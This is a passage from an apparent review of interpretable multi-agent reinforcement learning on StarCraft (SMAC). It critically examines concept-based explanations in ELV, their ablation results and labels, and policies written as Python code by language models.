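The concepts of all the units go into a variational autoencoder, which compresses them into a short description of the whole battle. From this description, the system calculates how much weight each concept deserves on its own (α) and in combination with teammates' concepts (β). The unit's Q-values are then

Q = w · [ sum of (α + β) × c over the 16 concepts ] + b

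with w and b learned for each order. Unlike the action patterns from 4t, the concepts take part in every decision, because the Q-values depend on nothing else.

To keep the concepts from becoming an arbitrary code, training also requires that one decoder can reconstruct the unit's observation from them and that another can reconstruct the full state from the compressed description. The units receive an extra reward when their next concepts are hard to predict, which encourages them to explore. This reward shrinks as training goes on.

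The design calculates the shared description from every unit's concepts, even during play. If a Stalker retreats from a Zealot that only its teammate can see, an explanation that cites the Zealot could therefore be correct. It would be wrong in a standard SMAC team, where each unit acts only on its own observations. The shared information may also give ELV an advantage over the methods it was compared with.

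Sun and colleagues tested ELV on 12 SMAC maps, six randomised SMACv2 scenarios and a food-gathering game, with five training runs each. Combined with QMIX's mixing network, it won over 90% of battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the hardest maps, and had the highest win rates in all the SMACv2 scenarios. With VDN's simple sum, it also reached high win rates on 6h_vs_8z and corridor, where ordinary VDN almost never won.

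These results depend on the exploration reward as well as the concepts. Without that reward, the team got stuck in poor strategies on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Its performance on that map also dropped sharply with eight concepts instead of 16, so a team that plays the hardest maps well may need more concepts than a viewer can easily follow.

### Does concept 2 mean "enemy 1"?

To label the concepts, Sun and colleagues measured how much a change in each one altered the reconstruction of each part of the observation. A matching algorithm then gave each part its own concept, choosing the pairs with the strongest total effect. On 3s_vs_5z, this produced 11 labels:

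- one for tracking each of the five enemies
- one for monitoring each of the two teammates
- movement direction, the unit's own state, unit type and the previous action.

These labels name inputs that SMAC already provides, not tactical ideas such as kiting or focus fire. The matching would also have produced 11 labels even if the concepts had no clear meaning, because it has to assign a different concept to every part of the observation. Sun and colleagues report that the strongest effects form clear blocks, which is better evidence than the labels.

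A concept can also contain much more information than its label suggests. The 16 concepts have 16 numbers each, for a total of 256, four times as many as the memory they come from. This layer doesn't force a unit to discard information, so the concept labelled "enemy 1" could also contain the positions of other enemies.

In the most direct check, Sun and colleagues forced one concept at a time to be absent (p = 0) or present (p = 1) throughout a battle. The unaltered team won every battle. Each altered version played ten:

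| Concept's label | Wins when forced absent | Wins when forced present |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Own state | 0 | 6 |
| Movement direction | 1 | 7 |
| Enemy 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Enemy 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Previous action | 6 | 9 |
| Enemy 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Enemy 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Unit type | 8 | 7 |
| Teammate 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Teammate 2 | 9 | 9 |

The largest effects are convincing evidence that the policy uses these concepts, but they do not show that the labels are right, because a concept that contained several kinds of information could also be essential for winning. Smaller differences, such as between six and eight wins, could easily be due to chance.

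The result for "unit type" gives reason for caution, because every ally on this map is a Stalker and every enemy is a Zealot, so the concept has nothing to distinguish. If the two or three lost battles were not due to chance, either the concept contained other information or fixing it produced values that the rest of the system had never received.

Sun and colleagues also followed one unit's "enemy 1" concept through a battle. Its activation fell as the enemy moved away around steps 15 to 30, recovered while the enemy was near, and dropped sharply when the enemy died at step 64. This is more direct evidence of what the concept means than the win rates are, although it covers only one concept in one battle. A concept for "a fight is going on nearby" might follow a similar curve. Plotting the "enemy 1" concept against the other four enemies would help rule this out.

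A stronger test would force the "enemy 1" concept to be absent for one step and record the change in every Q-value. If the label is right, the value of attacking enemy 1 should change much more than the value of attacking enemy 4.

Their account of teamwork needs similar caution. In one battle, unit 1 supported unit 3 from a distance while unit 3 chased an enemy. A score for how much unit 1 depended on unit 3 rose to 0.541, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a preference for the teammate engaging the key target. But an even split between two teammates would be 0.5, so the shift was very small.

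### Policies written as code

A language model can also write a policy as an ordinary program. *SMAC-R1* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among three roles, all played by DeepSeek-Coder-V2.5. A planner proposes skills and the conditions for using them, a coder turns the plan into a Python script, and a critic reads the results of test battles and suggests changes. The group's shorter paper, *LLM-SMAC* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reports scripts that won all ten test battles on 17 of SMAC's 23 maps and nine out of ten on two more. The method found no winning script on the other four maps, 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MMM2 and 6h_vs_8z.

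A single script commands the whole army, so these win rates are not directly comparable with those of teams where each unit has its own agent. The researchers call the scripts "open-loop" because the language model must plan before the battle begins. The scripts can still react during the battle, for example by choosing the closest enemy at each step.

The script determines every order, so anyone who can read Python can look up the rule behind it. The skill names are less reliable. In *SMAC-R1*, "focus fire" means attacking the weakest enemy, while an example in *LLM-SMAC* uses the same name for attacking the closest one, so a viewer who saw only the name could predict the wrong target.

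You can't always predict what a unit will do from accurate descriptions of each skill, because skills can conflict. Deng and colleagues describe units that receive an attack order from one skill and movement orders from two others. The explanation then has to include which order takes effect.

Code can make a hidden dependence on time easier to find. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) prints a complete policy for 3s5z_vs_3s6z, in which each unit runs its own copy on its local observations. The program keeps a step counter, the time of the unit's last shot and a memory of enemies. A reader can find out whether elapsed time affects an order by searching for the lines that use the counter, whereas doing so with a neural network requires experiments.

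These programs replace a trained team rather than explain one. A script that wins on 3m shows one way to win on that map, but a QMIX team might win for different reasons.

### What selects the order, and what people have tested

| | Readable object | Does it select the order? | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Soft trees and their feature weights | Yes, but only as a sum of 32 trees | Yes, but of credit weights, not trees |
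| Wai and colleagues | Short patterns of action | No, the program derives them from recordings | None reported |
| Sun and colleagues | Concepts with labels | The concepts do, but the labels come afterwards | None reported |
| Deng and colleagues | Python scripts with named skills | The code does, but the names have no effect | None reported |

In the one study with people, Liu and colleagues showed 20 participants frames from SMAC battles, 22 each for MIXRTs, VDN and QMIX, with the credit the method gave each unit. Participants rated how helpful the credits were on a five-point scale, without knowing which method had produced them. MIXRTs averaged 4.05, VDN 3.26 and QMIX 3.00.

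The ratings measure how well the credits fit what people saw in the frames, not whether the credits were correct or whether anyone could predict the next order. Liu and colleagues left the trees out of the study because they judged that the large number of features would frustrate non-experts. Experienced players might cope better.
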